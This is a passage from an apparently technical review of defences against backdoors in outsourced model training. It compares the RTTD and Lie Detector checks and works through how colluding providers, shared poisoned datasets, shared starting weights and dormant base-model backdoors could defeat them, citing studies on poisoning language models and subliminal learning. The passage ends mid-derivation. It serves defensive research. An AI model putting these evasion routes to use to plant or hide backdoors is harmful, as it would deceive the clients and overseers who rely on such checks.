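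The 240 checks also provide less evidence than 240 independent checks would, because the 16 providers in a run share a single set of distances and the same eight attacks were used throughout. The "providers" were separate machines running the researchers' own implementation with different random seeds. Real companies may use different software and hardware, which could push honest models further apart. RTTD would then have to find a looser cluster, and might flag a provider for tampering when it had only used another version of a library.

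In some of the runs, the starting weights already contained a backdoor from earlier training. The providers that trained honestly from these weights all passed, so RTTD does not flag honest providers for earlier tampering. But a pass also does not show whether the sub-run's starting weights were clean, so a client can end up with a backdoored model even if every checked sub-run passes.

RTTD has had only one small test outside image classification. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, to sort news articles by topic, with three clean and two malicious providers. One malicious provider used special words as its trigger, and the other used Hidden Killer, an attack triggered by a particular sentence structure. RTTD classified all five providers correctly. Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues know of no comparable distance for models that generate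 text or images. CKA may be a candidate because Wang and colleagues use it on such models, but nobody appears to have tried it in RTTD.

### The need for about six clean providers

Jia and colleagues varied the number of providers and looked for the smallest share of clean ones that kept accuracy above 95 percent. That share fell from 75 percent with 8 providers to 27.3 percent with 22, which is six clean providers in both cases. Keeping accuracy above 95 percent therefore depends on the number of clean providers, which has to be about six.

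The statistical test explains most of this. Its result is strongest when all of the provider's distances are larger than all those in the cluster. If the two sets have a and b members and come from the same source, every way of dividing the a + b ranks between them is equally likely, and only two of those ways put one set entirely above the other. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 2 divided by the number of ways to choose b items from a + b.

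| Clean providers | Distances in the cluster | Distances tested | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 0.0000003 |

With three or four clean providers, the p-value can never fall below 0.01, so the client cannot reject any provider, however obvious the tampering. Five clean providers would be enough only if the separation were complete or nearly complete. The 0.2 in the first row is also the p-value Jia and colleagues report for backdoored models with only five providers in total.

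For such small groups they replace the test with one based on the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The new test scores how far each of the provider's distances lies from the cluster, and the client rejects the provider if the third quartile of these scores (the value that a quarter of them exceed) is larger than any score inside the cluster. This method detected every malicious provider in their experiments with five providers. They concede that the third quartile is an arbitrary choice based on these results and may not suit other settings. The BERT experiment must have used this test or a different threshold, since the usual test could not have rejected any provider in it.

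### The chance of catching an attack, and the cost

Checking only some sub-runs saves money but leaves gaps. The worst case for the client is an attacker who can plant a lasting backdoor in a single training step. The probability that this step falls within a checked sub-run is

chance of detection = m × k / T

and the other n − 1 providers have to carry out

extra training steps = m × k × (n − 1)

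Jia and colleagues give an example with 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps, so T is 90,000. A client that checks nine sub-runs has a 9 × 2,000 / 90,000 = 20 percent chance of catching the one-step attack. With 16 providers, this takes 9 × 2,000 × 15 = 270,000 extra steps, three times the original training. With eight providers, it takes 126,000 extra steps, or 1.4 times the original training, but six of the eight have to be clean. Dividing the second formula by T shows that the extra training, as a multiple of the original, equals the chance of detection times n − 1. Certain detection with 16 providers would mean paying for the training 16 times.

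Real backdoors are probably easier to catch. Further training on clean data tends to erase a backdoor, so the attacker may have to reinforce it in many sub-runs. If the attacker tampers with five of the 45, nine random checks have a 69 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it tampers with ten, the chance is 92 percent. The end of training is the most dangerous time, because little training remains to erase a backdoor. Jia and colleagues rely on the provider not knowing how many sub-runs there will be, although it might get a hint from a falling learning rate.

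These probabilities assume that a check never fails. At the very start of training, from random weights, RTTD's accuracy was only 74 percent, because honest models drift apart quickly at that stage. Jia and colleagues argue that a backdoor planted so early is unlikely to survive, and they confirmed this for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The probabilities also assume that the primary provider can't tell which sub-runs the client is checking. If the client sends a job to everyone at once, another provider could tip off the primary one, even if it never tampers with anything. The client could prevent this by sending the job to the others only after the primary provider has returned its weights.

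The client also has to compute the distances. At the default settings, Zest needs about two million queries for 16 models. A query takes roughly a third as much compute as training on the same image, so with batches of 128 the queries are equivalent to about 5,300 training steps per checked sub-run, compared with 30,000 by the other providers. Jia and colleagues' formula gives a much higher figure because it counts the work for every pair of models, but the client can compute each signature once and reuse it.

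### What RTTD and Lie Detector ask of clients and providers

| | Lie Detector | RTTD |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | Two, neither of which has to be clean | About six clean ones, besides any malicious ones |
| Timing | After training, on finished models | During training |
| The client's own work | Trigger search and fine-tuning | Querying every returned model |
| The providers' work | One complete training job each | One complete job for the primary provider and short jobs for the others |
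| Result | Backdoored models and an approximate trigger | Providers that departed from the order in a checked sub-run |

A client can apply Lie Detector to two models that it bought long ago, because Wang and colleagues treat the training as a black box. RTTD requires planning before the first training step, and every provider has to accept starting weights from the client and return the full weights after each job. A provider that keeps the weights and sells only access to a model could not take part in this form of the method. With RTTD, however, the client does no training itself, not even the fine-tuning that Lie Detector depends on.

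Lie Detector and RTTD differ more in what they assume about providers than in how much work they require. Lie Detector can in principle expose backdoors in both of its models, whereas an RTTD client has to know that at least a certain number of providers are clean, without being able to tell beforehand which ones. Jia and colleagues suggest that a client could also use RTTD as an entrance test, giving all candidates a trial job, possibly on synthetic data, and hiring only those that pass. This would avoid repeated checks during the real training, but a provider could pass the trial honestly and tamper with the model afterwards.

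## When providers train on the same poisoned data

If several providers train on the same poisoned data, the difference between models that Lie Detector and RTTD rely on can disappear. Two such providers are enough to undermine Lie Detector's comparison, while the effect on RTTD depends on how many providers trained on the poisoned data.

### How a shared backdoor cancels out

Suppose a backdoor in one model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 95 percent on a set of triggered images, and a clean model assigns 10 percent of those images to the attacker's class because they belong to it. The two models then give different answers on at least 85 percent of the images. If the second model has the same backdoor with the same ASR, both give the attacker's answer on at least 90 percent of the images, so they can disagree on at most 10 percent. Comparing their answers therefore reveals few disagreements,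 even on images that contain the trigger.

The same thing can happen to CKA, the similarity score that Lie Detector uses. When each model has only one feature, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two lists of values. Take four triggered images. A clean model still tells them apart and gives them the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. A backdoored model treats them almost alike and gives 5, 5, 6 and 5. After centring, the values are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the clean model and −0.25, −0.25, 0.75 and −0.25 for the backdoored one. The products of corresponding values add up to 0.5, and the squares add up to 5 and 0.75, so

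CKA = 0.5² / (5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.07

A second model with the same backdoor gives 6, 6, 8 and 6. Its centred values are twice those of the first backdoored model, so their CKA is 1. A client that received only the two backdoored models would therefore see perfect agreement, and would miss the strong sign of the trigger that appears when either is compared with the clean model.

This example assumes that the third image stands out slightly in both backdoored models. If the second image stood out in one of them instead, so that its values were 6, 8, 6 and 6, the CKA would be only 0.11, although both models would still send all four images to the attacker's class. Both models push all triggered images to one place, but CKA misses this similarity because it subtracts the average and ignores scale. It compares only the small differences that remain. A shared backdoor therefore has to cancel out when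 the models' answers are compared, but it is an open question whether it also cancels out in CKA. Training on the same poisoned images might make the remaining differences alike too. The CKA values that Wang and colleagues published appear to cover only pairs with at least one clean model, so they don't show what happens when both models are backdoored.

### What the trigger search can still use

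A shared backdoor doesn't affect Lie Detector's output loss, size penalty or fine-tuning test, but the CKA term can lead the search away from the trigger. The term steers the search toward inputs with low CKA, and CKA may be high on a shared trigger.

Suppose the CKA term and the output loss have equal weight, and there is no size penalty. On the planted trigger, CKA is 1 and the model gives the attacker's class a probability of 90 percent, which is a cross-entropy of about 0.1, so the total is 1.1. One model also has an accidental weakness, a patch that makes it give the same class a probability of only 60 percent. The cross-entropy is then about 0.5, but the other model doesn't share the weakness, so CKA is 0.3 and the total is 0.8. The search minimizes the total, so it settles on the accidental patch. The fine-tuning test then finds no planted backdoor, and the client accepts both models.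 The numbers are invented, but the conflict between the two terms follows from the method's objective.

The client could run the search again without the CKA term, but it would then be using an ordinary single-model detector on each model, with the weaknesses of such detectors. The fine-tuning test may also be unreliable for language models. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), standard safety fine-tuning does little to remove a backdoor in most cases. This evidence is indirect, because Lie Detector instead trains the model briefly on its original task, but a backdoor that survives one kind of fine-tuning may survive the other.

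### Five copies of one backdoored model

Experiments on collusion between providers are rare. *SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding adversaries in machine learning, collected 28 papers in which one attacker poisons the training data and another attacks the finished model, and 12 in which the colluding attackers all target finished models. Two providers that plant the same backdoor fit neither group. The closest experiment is a small test of RTTD by Jia and colleagues.

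The test starts from a client with only three providers, one of them malicious. Comparing one model from each gives three distances, one between the two clean models and two between a clean model and the backdoored one. Three distances are too few to recognise a cluster, so the client orders the same job five times from each provider and treats the 15 models as if they came from 15 providers. The malicious provider returns five copies of a single backdoored model, which is equivalent to perfect collusion among five providers.

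The backdoored models were closer to one another than the clean models were. Their distances to the clean models also clustered, whereas in the main experiments, which used eight different backdoors, such distances were scattered. RTTD still identified the malicious provider.

The closeness of the backdoored models is not evidence about poisoned data, because identical copies are at distance zero whatever they contain. A client could also recognise such copies without RTTD, since honest training runs with different random seeds practically never produce the same weights. Providers that trained separately on the same poisoned data would return models that differ by chance, as honest providers do. This form of collusion is more realistic, but the test did not include it.

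### Why honest providers have to be in the majority

Jia and colleagues attribute RTTD's success in this test to the clean majority. The numbers of pairs show how much depends on it:

| Kind of pair | 5 colluders among 15 | 8 colluders among 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Two clean models | 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 | 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 |
| Two backdoored models | 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 | 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 |
| One clean, one backdoored | 10 × 5 = 50 | 8 × 8 = 64 |
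| All pairs | 105 | 120 |

A client that knows that ten of the 15 models are clean sorts the distances and looks for the 45 consecutive ones with the smallest variance. There are only ten distances between backdoored models, too few to make up this set. But if the client assumed that only five models were clean, it would look for ten consecutive distances, and the ten between backdoored models would have no variance because they are all zero. When providers collude, assuming fewer clean models can therefore lead the client to select the backdoored ones, even though the assumption seems cautious.

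The 50 mixed pairs could also mislead RTTD, though less obviously, because they too form a cluster and there are enough of them to fill a stretch of 45. They did not mislead it in the test, presumably because the distances between clean models varied even less, but the number of pairs alone does not rule this error out. With c clean models and b colluders, there are c(c − 1)/2 clean pairs and c × b mixed ones, so clean pairs outnumber mixed ones only if c is greater than 2b + 1. With five colluders, that would take at least 12 clean models instead of ten.

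When eight of the 16 providers collude, the client no longer has an honest majority to protect it. If the colluders return identical copies, the 28 distances between them are all zero and have no variance, so a client using RTTD takes them for the clean cluster. All eight colluders then pass, because each one's seven distances to the others match the cluster exactly. All eight honest providers fail, because their distances are all larger than zero, which gives the lowest p-value possible with these numbers, about 0.0000003.

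If the eight colluders instead trained separately on the same poisoned data, all 16 providers would probably pass. The colluders' models should differ from one another about as much as honest models do. RTTD judges each provider with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares only the sizes of distances, not which models they belong to, so a colluder's seven distances to its partners would look normal.

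Both outcomes follow from RTTD's rules, but Jia and colleagues tested neither. They also warn that many judgements could be wrong once malicious providers are at least as numerous as honest ones. Without collusion, six honest providers out of 15 (40 percent) are enough for an accuracy above 95 percent. If all the malicious providers collude, at least eight of the 15 have to be honest, and even that may not be enough because of the mixed pairs. The gap grows with the number of providers. Among 22, six honest providers are enough if the malicious ones act separately, but a majority of at least 12 is needed if they all collude.

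Ordering the same job several times does not help, because if two of three providers collude, they still supply 10 of the 15 models.

### Partly shared poison

Providers may share only part of a backdoor. They might use the same trigger with different targets, apply the same recipe to different images, or share only some of their poisoned images. No published experiment compares separately trained models in these cases, so predictions have to rely on reasoning and on experiments with single models.

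If two models have the same trigger but different targets, comparing their answers would easily reveal the disagreement, but CKA might not. Suppose one model gives four triggered images the values 5, 5, 6 and 5, and the other gives them −9, −9, −8 and −9. The two sets of values are far apart, but their CKA is 1 because centring subtracts each model's mean. Lie Detector's output loss could still recover the trigger from each model separately. The client would then notice that almost the same patch pushes the two models towards different classes.

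If providers use the same trigger and target but poison different images, they probably end up with the same backdoor. An experiment in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) supports this indirectly. The researchers added ten triggers to CIFAR-10's training set of 50,000 images, each on its own randomly chosen images, and trained four kinds of network on it. When all triggers had the same target and each was on 500 images, the average attack success rate was 98.5 percent. Randomly chosen images evidently worked, so a provider's choice of images should matter little.

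The number of poisoned images matters much more, and so it also matters how many of them two providers have in common. These are the ASRs for three of the triggers and the average for all ten:

| Poisoned images per trigger | Dynamic (pattern varies with the image) | BadNets (small patch) | WaNet (slight warping) | Average of ten triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
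| 50 | 99.1% | 100% | 73.1% | 82.9% |
| 25 | 97.9% | 96.4% | 23.2% | 64.0% |
| 10 | 90.3% | 42.8% | 5.4% | 33.3% |

Suppose one provider trains on all 500 poisoned images and another on ten of them. If the ASRs in the table apply, two models with the WaNet trigger would disagree on at least 92 percent of triggered images, and a comparison should expose the backdoor. With the Dynamic trigger, both models would give the attacker's answer on at least 90 percent of the images, and the comparison would miss the backdoor. The result therefore depends on the trigger as well as the size of the overlap. The ASRs are averages over four kinds of network that learned nine other triggers at the same time, so a particular pair of models could differ from them considerably.

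Even different triggers may not guarantee that the models disagree. Li and colleagues also planted several backdoors in one network, one after another, and found that some triggers activated other backdoors as well as their own. The trigger from the Trojan attack activated the Dynamic backdoor with an ASR of 94 percent, and the Dynamic trigger activated the Trojan backdoor with an ASR of 79 percent. They suspect that the two patterns have similar pixels. If this also happens between separately trained models with the same target, one provider's model may respond to the other provider's trigger, which would remove part of the difference between the models.

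*Coward* (2025) offers a related explanation, that networks represent different triggers in the same region of their feature space because all triggers look unlike normal inputs. In its experiment, a ResNet received a WaNet backdoor and then a pixel-pattern backdoor with a different target. As the network learned the second backdoor, the ASR of the first fell steadily, and clearly more than during ordinary fine-tuning. Backdoors with different targets can therefore interfere with each other within one network, but it is unknown whether they also make two separate networks look more alike.

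### Poisoned datasets that many developers use

Providers can share poisoned data without knowing it. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025) describes a market in which companies such as Appen and TELUS International collect data from many contributors and sell it to model developers. A malicious contributor can slip poisoned examples into this data, and every developer that buys it may then train the same backdoor into its models. The seller may also be the attacker. *Where the Devil Hides* warns that a supplier of training data for detectors of faked faces could sell the trigger to people who want to fool the detectors.

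If the client supplies the poisoned dataset to the providers, their models differ only by chance, and all providers pass RTTD. This result is correct by RTTD's own standard, because every provider followed the order. A majority of honest providers does not help, since the honest providers also deliver backdoored models.

Shared poisoned data is worse for Lie Detector than collusion between two providers, because it can also undermine the fine-tuning test. The client fine-tunes each model on 10 percent of its own dataset, which it believes to be clean. If 500 of 50,000 images carry a trigger, a random tenth contains about 50 of them. Further training on these images may maintain the backdoor instead of weakening it. If so, the ASR stays high and the client accepts the model. Nobody has tested this case, but the problem follows from how the test works. The client is then left with little more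 than the output loss for detecting the backdoor.

The client holds the poisoned examples and can search for them, which is its one advantage over a client whose providers poisoned the data secretly. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* points out that existing search methods often need some data known to be clean, and that they are sensitive to the poisoning rate and the type of trigger.

A very small amount of poison may be enough to compromise a large language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents in the pre-training data (the large body of text on which a language model first learns), rather than on their percentage. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a certain percentage of this data. In the experiments, 250 poisoned documents compromised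 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The largest dataset had 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so if a document has 1,000 tokens on average, 250 documents make up about one millionth of it.

This makes a common cause more plausible. Two providers might train models of different sizes and add different amounts of their own clean text, but if both include the same 250 documents, both models could acquire the backdoor. The added clean text would not protect either of them. The same pattern held when the poison entered during fine-tuning, so a client that orders only fine-tuning is not safe from it. Li and colleagues' results for images neither confirm nor contradict this pattern, because their dataset size was fixed, so the number and share of poisoned images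 rose together.

Several attackers can also poison the same public dataset. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the ten triggers worked almost as well together when they had different targets, as long as each was on 500 images. The average ASR was then 86 to 88 percent. With ten images each, it fell to 23 percent for randomly chosen targets, and to 3 percent when the target was always the class after the correct one. Several backdoors in one model also make the remaining single-model tests less useful. Li and colleagues tried four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, and none could accurately identify the attackers' targets. None of the five removal methods they tried, including ordinary fine-tuning, completely eliminated any of the ten triggers. Lie Detector's fine-tuning test could still work, because it only requires ASR to drop by more than 20 percentage points.

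### The same poison in different architectures

At high poisoning rates, the evidence suggests that a client can't rely on different network designs to learn different things from the same poisoned data. Li and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring areas, and two vision transformers, which relate distant parts of the image to each other directly, on CIFAR-10. With 500 images per trigger and a common target, the attack success rate averaged 98.5 percent across the four networks, so each must have averaged at least 94 percent over the ten triggers.

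A second experiment, on 26,000 images from 20 ImageNet classes, gives separate results for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-Base). The table shows the ASR of five triggers with a common target at two total poisoning rates:

| Trigger | ResNet-50, 10% poisoned | ViT-Base, 10% poisoned | ResNet-50, 1% poisoned | ViT-Base, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.2% | 97.9% | 6.2% | 9.3% |
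| Trojan | 18.6% | 43.9% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| Blend | 92.4% | 99.7% | 38.2% | 91.7% |
| SIG | 73.1% | 96.9% | 50.9% | 55.2% |
| Nash | 92.1% | 95.8% | 52.0% | 72.2% |

At the higher rate, both networks learned four of the five triggers well. For example, they must both have given the attacker's answer on at least 88 percent of images with the BadNets patch. At the lower rate, the BadNets and Trojan triggers hardly worked in either network, since guessing among 20 classes would succeed 5 percent of the time. Only the Blend trigger clearly separated the networks, with ASRs of 38.2 and 91.7 percent. They must have disagreed on more than half of the images with that trigger, which is the kind of difference a comparison needs to detect a backdoor.

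Comparing models with different architectures can therefore sometimes expose a poisoned dataset, but it did not do so reliably at either high or low poisoning rates. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the architecture, because Li and colleagues trained the convolutional networks from scratch but started the transformers from publicly available pre-trained weights.

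## When models start from the same weights

Two models trained on the same poisoned images still differ by chance, and much of that difference comes from the starting weights, which each provider often draws at random. If the providers start from the same weights, their models may end up more alike. This can help a client find a backdoor that only one model has, but it can also hide one that both share. Both effects are much stronger when the common starting weights come from earlier training than when they are random.

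### What separate random starts contribute

Researchers often picture training as a descent through a landscape in which each location is a possible set of weights and its height is the error. Training ends in a low-lying region, or basin, and a large network has many basins of similar depth. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) reports that networks with different random starts end up in entirely different basins, while snapshots from a single training run make similar predictions even when their weights are far apart. Engineers therefore train several networks from different seeds (the numbers that determine the random draw) and average their answers, so that the networks partly correct one another's errors. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives five as a common number of networks. A client who compares models can mistake the same variety for tampering.

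To find out whether two networks are in the same basin, researchers mix their weights W₁ and W₂ in varying proportions and measure the error of each mixture:

mixed weights = (1 − λ) × W₁ + λ × W₂, with λ between 0 and 1

The barrier is the highest error along this path minus the average error of the two networks. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, which means a straight path of low error joins them.

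Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested whether a common random start is enough for this. They trained two copies of an untrained network on the same images, but in a different order and with different random alterations. Only the copies of LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, were connected. For all the larger networks, the error rose to the level of random guessing somewhere along the path. ResNet-20 has an error of about 8 percent on CIFAR-10, and guessing among the dataset's ten classes gives 90 percent, so the barrier was about 82 percentage points.

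The result changed when Frankle and colleagues trained a single network for a while before copying it. On CIFAR-10, the copies were connected if they had shared the first 1.5 percent of training for VGG-16, or the first 3 percent for ResNet-20. Two larger networks trained on ImageNet needed 16 and 20 percent.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) also removed the remaining randomness. They trained two copies of ResNet-20 on the same images in the same order, but slightly changed the starting weights of one copy. Changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. Changes of the same size had much less effect when made just 0.5 percent of the way through training. Two companies with different hardware could hardly match their calculations closely enough to avoid such small differences at the start, so sharing only random starting weights would probably do little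 to make colluding providers' models more similar.

Two models in the same basin can still give different answers. Frankle and colleagues counted the test images that the two copies classified differently, and for full-sized networks this number hardly depended on how long the copies had trained together. For a ResNet-20 with most of its weights removed, longer shared training did reduce the number, from about 1,100 to 350 of 10,000 images. Sharing the beginning of training may therefore do little to reduce the chance disagreement that a client sees when it compares only the answers of full-sized networks.

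### Starting from a pre-trained model

Starting from the same pre-trained model has a much larger effect. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared networks fine-tuned from a model that could already classify ImageNet photographs with networks trained from random weights on the same new tasks. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, but clear barriers between two networks trained from random weights, even when both had started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned networks also made more similar mistakes.

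The distances between the networks' weights point the same way. Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights:

| New task | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks from random weights | Fine-tuned network and its starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 |
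| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |

The common starting point explains only part of this closeness. On photographs, a fine-tuned network ended at a distance of about 165 from its starting point. Unrelated directions in a space of so many dimensions are almost at right angles, so two networks that had each moved that far in unrelated directions would be √2 × 165 ≈ 233 apart. The measured distance is 193, so they must also have moved partly in the same direction.

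Language models are less predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT with different amounts of pre-training. On two of the tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. They found a similar pattern on mathematics problems in OLMo, a larger language model, and suspect that long pre-training can make a model brittle. If so, honest providers that fine-tune the same language model may return considerably different models, which would make it harder for RTTD to recognise the clean cluster. Jia and colleagues' only language experiment, with three honest providers, is too small to rule this out.

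### Weight distance and CKA

In principle, a difference in starting weights should affect weight distance more than CKA, which ignores rotations of the features. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, tested whether they could use CKA to detect similarities between networks with different starting weights. They trained ten identically built networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. They found the correct layer 99.3 percent of the time with CKA and 45.4 percent of the time with an older method based on linear regression. The CKA between networks also rose towards 1 as they made the layers wider.

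The measurements by Neyshabur and colleagues do not fit this expectation. On chest X-rays, they compared the features of ResNet-50 networks at five depths:

| Part of the network | CKA of two fine-tuned networks | CKA of two networks from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.671 | 0.002 |
| Layer 1 | 0.823 | 0.009 |
| Layer 2 | 0.605 | 0.0004 |
| Layer 3 | 0.409 | 0.0004 |
| Layer 4 | 0.163 | 0.042 |

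The weight distances for the same task were 200 and 255, so here the common start affected CKA far more than weight distance. The CKA scores close to zero are odd, because Kornblith and colleagues found early layers to be especially similar across networks. Wang and colleagues also report a CKA of 0.872 between clean ResNet-18 models at the fourth layer, where Neyshabur and colleagues got only 0.163 even with a common pre-trained start. The experiments used different images and networks, and perhaps different ways of computing CKA. A client therefore has to measure how much clean models differ in its own setting, rather than take a normal CKA value from the literature.

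Weight distance isn't a reliable substitute for measuring barriers. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, networks whose weights were farther apart also had higher barriers between them, but in fine-tuned language models the two measures had little or no relation. An angle computed from CKA also rose with the barriers on CIFAR-10, but it was slightly above zero even for networks without a barrier, probably because such networks can still treat individual images differently.

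### When a common start helps and when it hurts

RTTD deliberately starts all providers from the same weights for each stretch of training it checks. In the main experiment of Jia and colleagues, with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, this stretch began halfway through training. Frankle and colleagues found that copies of this network stay connected if they share just the first 3 percent of training, so honest providers had little opportunity to drift apart. In their ablation studies, Jia and colleagues varied the length of the stretch, its position in the training and several other settings, but not whether the providers shared their starting weights, so the size of the benefit from sharing them is unknown.

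A rough calculation shows where it comes from. If chance and tampering move the weights in unrelated directions, the squares of their contributions add up:

distance² = chance difference² + tampering difference²

Take chance differences of 800 for separate starts and 190 for a common one, close to the values for photographs above, and suppose that tampering contributes 100. With separate starts, a clean and a backdoored model are √(800² + 100²) ≈ 806 apart, less than 1 percent more than two clean models. With a common start they are √(190² + 100²) ≈ 215 apart, 13 percent more than two clean models. Whether the client notices also depends on how much the distances vary from one clean pair to another. (The tampering figure is invented.)

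If both providers have trained the same backdoor into their models, the tampering difference is close to zero. The two models are then as far apart as two clean ones, 800 or 190 depending on the kind of start, so the distance between their weights doesn't reveal the backdoor. Separate starts can still help if they make the models respond differently to the trigger.

Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and found that their features agreed in only about ten of the 64 dimensions of the layer just before the output. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the networks probably agreed mainly on what separates the classes. A successful backdoor largely removes that separation on triggered images, and networks with different starts agree less on the small differences that remain. Two models with the same backdoor could therefore have a low CKA on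 triggered images, which would help Lie Detector find the trigger. A common pre-trained start would probably make the remaining differences more alike and remove this advantage. This inference comes from clean networks on ordinary images and still needs to be tested on triggered ones.

Starting from the same weights therefore helps only if the comparison includes models without the backdoor. One such model is enough when a client compares two models, while RTTD needs enough of them to form the clean cluster. If every model has the same backdoor, a common start can only remove differences that might have exposed it. A client doesn't know beforehand whether every model will have the backdoor, so a common start suits it better if it mainly fears a single dishonest provider, and separate starts if it mainly fears collusion.

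A client that orders models trained from separate random weights can also check whether the providers complied. On the clip art task, two fine-tuned networks were 178 apart and two networks trained from random weights were 822 apart, so an unusually small distance would suggest a shared pre-trained start. A shared start would show that the providers had not followed the order, but not that they had planted a backdoor.

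### A backdoor in the base model

The starting weights can themselves contain a backdoor. If it survives fine-tuning, honest providers that fine-tune those weights will all pass it on.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether three kinds of backdoor in a model for German traffic signs would survive fine-tuning on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. An ordinary backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, and one that the attacker wrote directly into the weights disappeared after a single epoch. The third kind remained after many epochs because it was part of the network's architecture, not its weights. In outsourced training, the client usually specifies the architecture, so a client that copied a compromised design would send this backdoor to every provider.

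A backdoor can also stay inactive until someone adapts the base model. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied visual prompt learning, in which the base model's weights stay fixed. The user learns a pattern of pixels, such as a border around each image, that makes the model perform a new task. In the *BadBone* attack, the backdoor works only when an image contains both the learned pattern and the attacker's trigger. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that the trigger alone had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.10 percent in one test, the same as in a clean model. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, the ASR of a backdoored ResNet-50 was 98.66 percent. The attack also worked when users learned a different form of pattern than the attacker had prepared for.

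Existing defences mostly failed. Help Net Security reports that two detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified all six backdoored models as clean. Another detector, MNTD, detected the backdoor in one larger architecture but missed it in most of the ResNet models. One removal method suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to be useful.

The same dormancy would hide the backdoor from a comparison made too early. A client that compared the backdoored base model with a clean one would find no disagreement on images with the trigger alone. If two providers then adapted the backdoored model to the client's task, both adapted models would respond to the trigger, and comparing them could also miss the backdoor. The client would be more likely to detect it by comparing models that the providers had adapted from base models with different origins.

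For the attack to work, the attacker needs data similar to the client's. When the data matched poorly, one adapted model became almost useless for its real task. The client also has to use prompt learning and follow the provider's recommendation for matching the model's original classes to the new ones, so the attack success rate of 98.66 percent does not apply to clients whose providers fine-tune the weights in the ordinary way. There are no known cases of the attack outside the laboratory.

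### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared base model may also allow one model to influence another through data that look harmless. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. The experimenters instruct a language model, the teacher, to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then ask it for unrelated output, such as continuations of number sequences. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on this output alone. When they then ask the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes answers with enthusiasm for cats, although the fine-tuning data contained no mention of them.

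Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 family and the open model Qwen2.5-7B, but not when teacher and student had different base models. Other researchers found it in Gemma 3. A flaw might therefore pass from one provider's model to another's if the first model generated text that the second provider used to fine-tune the same base model, and a search of that text might find nothing suspicious.

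However, backdoors differ greatly from the traits in these experiments, which were preferences that appear in answers to ordinary questions, without any trigger. The transfer is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's data also strengthens related traits, though the effects become more specific as training continues.

It is also unclear how widely the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If this is right, providers that train all of a model's weights may not pass on traits in this way. The experiments with OpenAI's models can't settle this, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

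## Shared learning rates and epoch counts, and all three kinds of sharing together

In both Lie Detector and RTTD, the client dictates the training settings, the data and the architecture. Two honest providers therefore normally use the same schedule. A shared schedule suggests collusion only if both providers departed from the client's instructions in the same way, for example by training for twice as many epochs.

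Jia and colleagues assume that malicious providers do not use identical training settings, but a provider that poisons the data and otherwise follows the client's instructions uses the same settings as the other providers. RTTD would probably work under a weaker assumption. In one of their tests, malicious providers kept the client's learning rate, and the distances involving their models still varied much more than those between clean models, because each malicious provider had its own backdoor.

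Sharing a schedule therefore does not hide a backdoor by itself, but the schedule does affect how much honest models differ by chance and how strongly a tampered model learns its backdoor.

### How far training moves a model

In plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient g, so the schedule limits how far a model can travel:

distance from start ≤ η₁‖g₁‖ + η₂‖g₂‖ + … + η_T‖g_T‖

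If every gradient has a length of 1, 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 can move the model by at most 20, and the same number of steps at 0.001 can move it by at most 2. Models usually move much less because successive steps partly cancel out.

Honest models that start from the same weights drift apart because they see the examples in a different order. A simplified picture of late training shows how this drift depends on the schedule. Suppose that a single weight w lies near the bottom of a valley, where its gradient is h × w plus random noise with variance σ². Each step shrinks w by a factor of 1 − ηh and adds noise with variance η²σ². The spread of w stops growing when these two effects balance:

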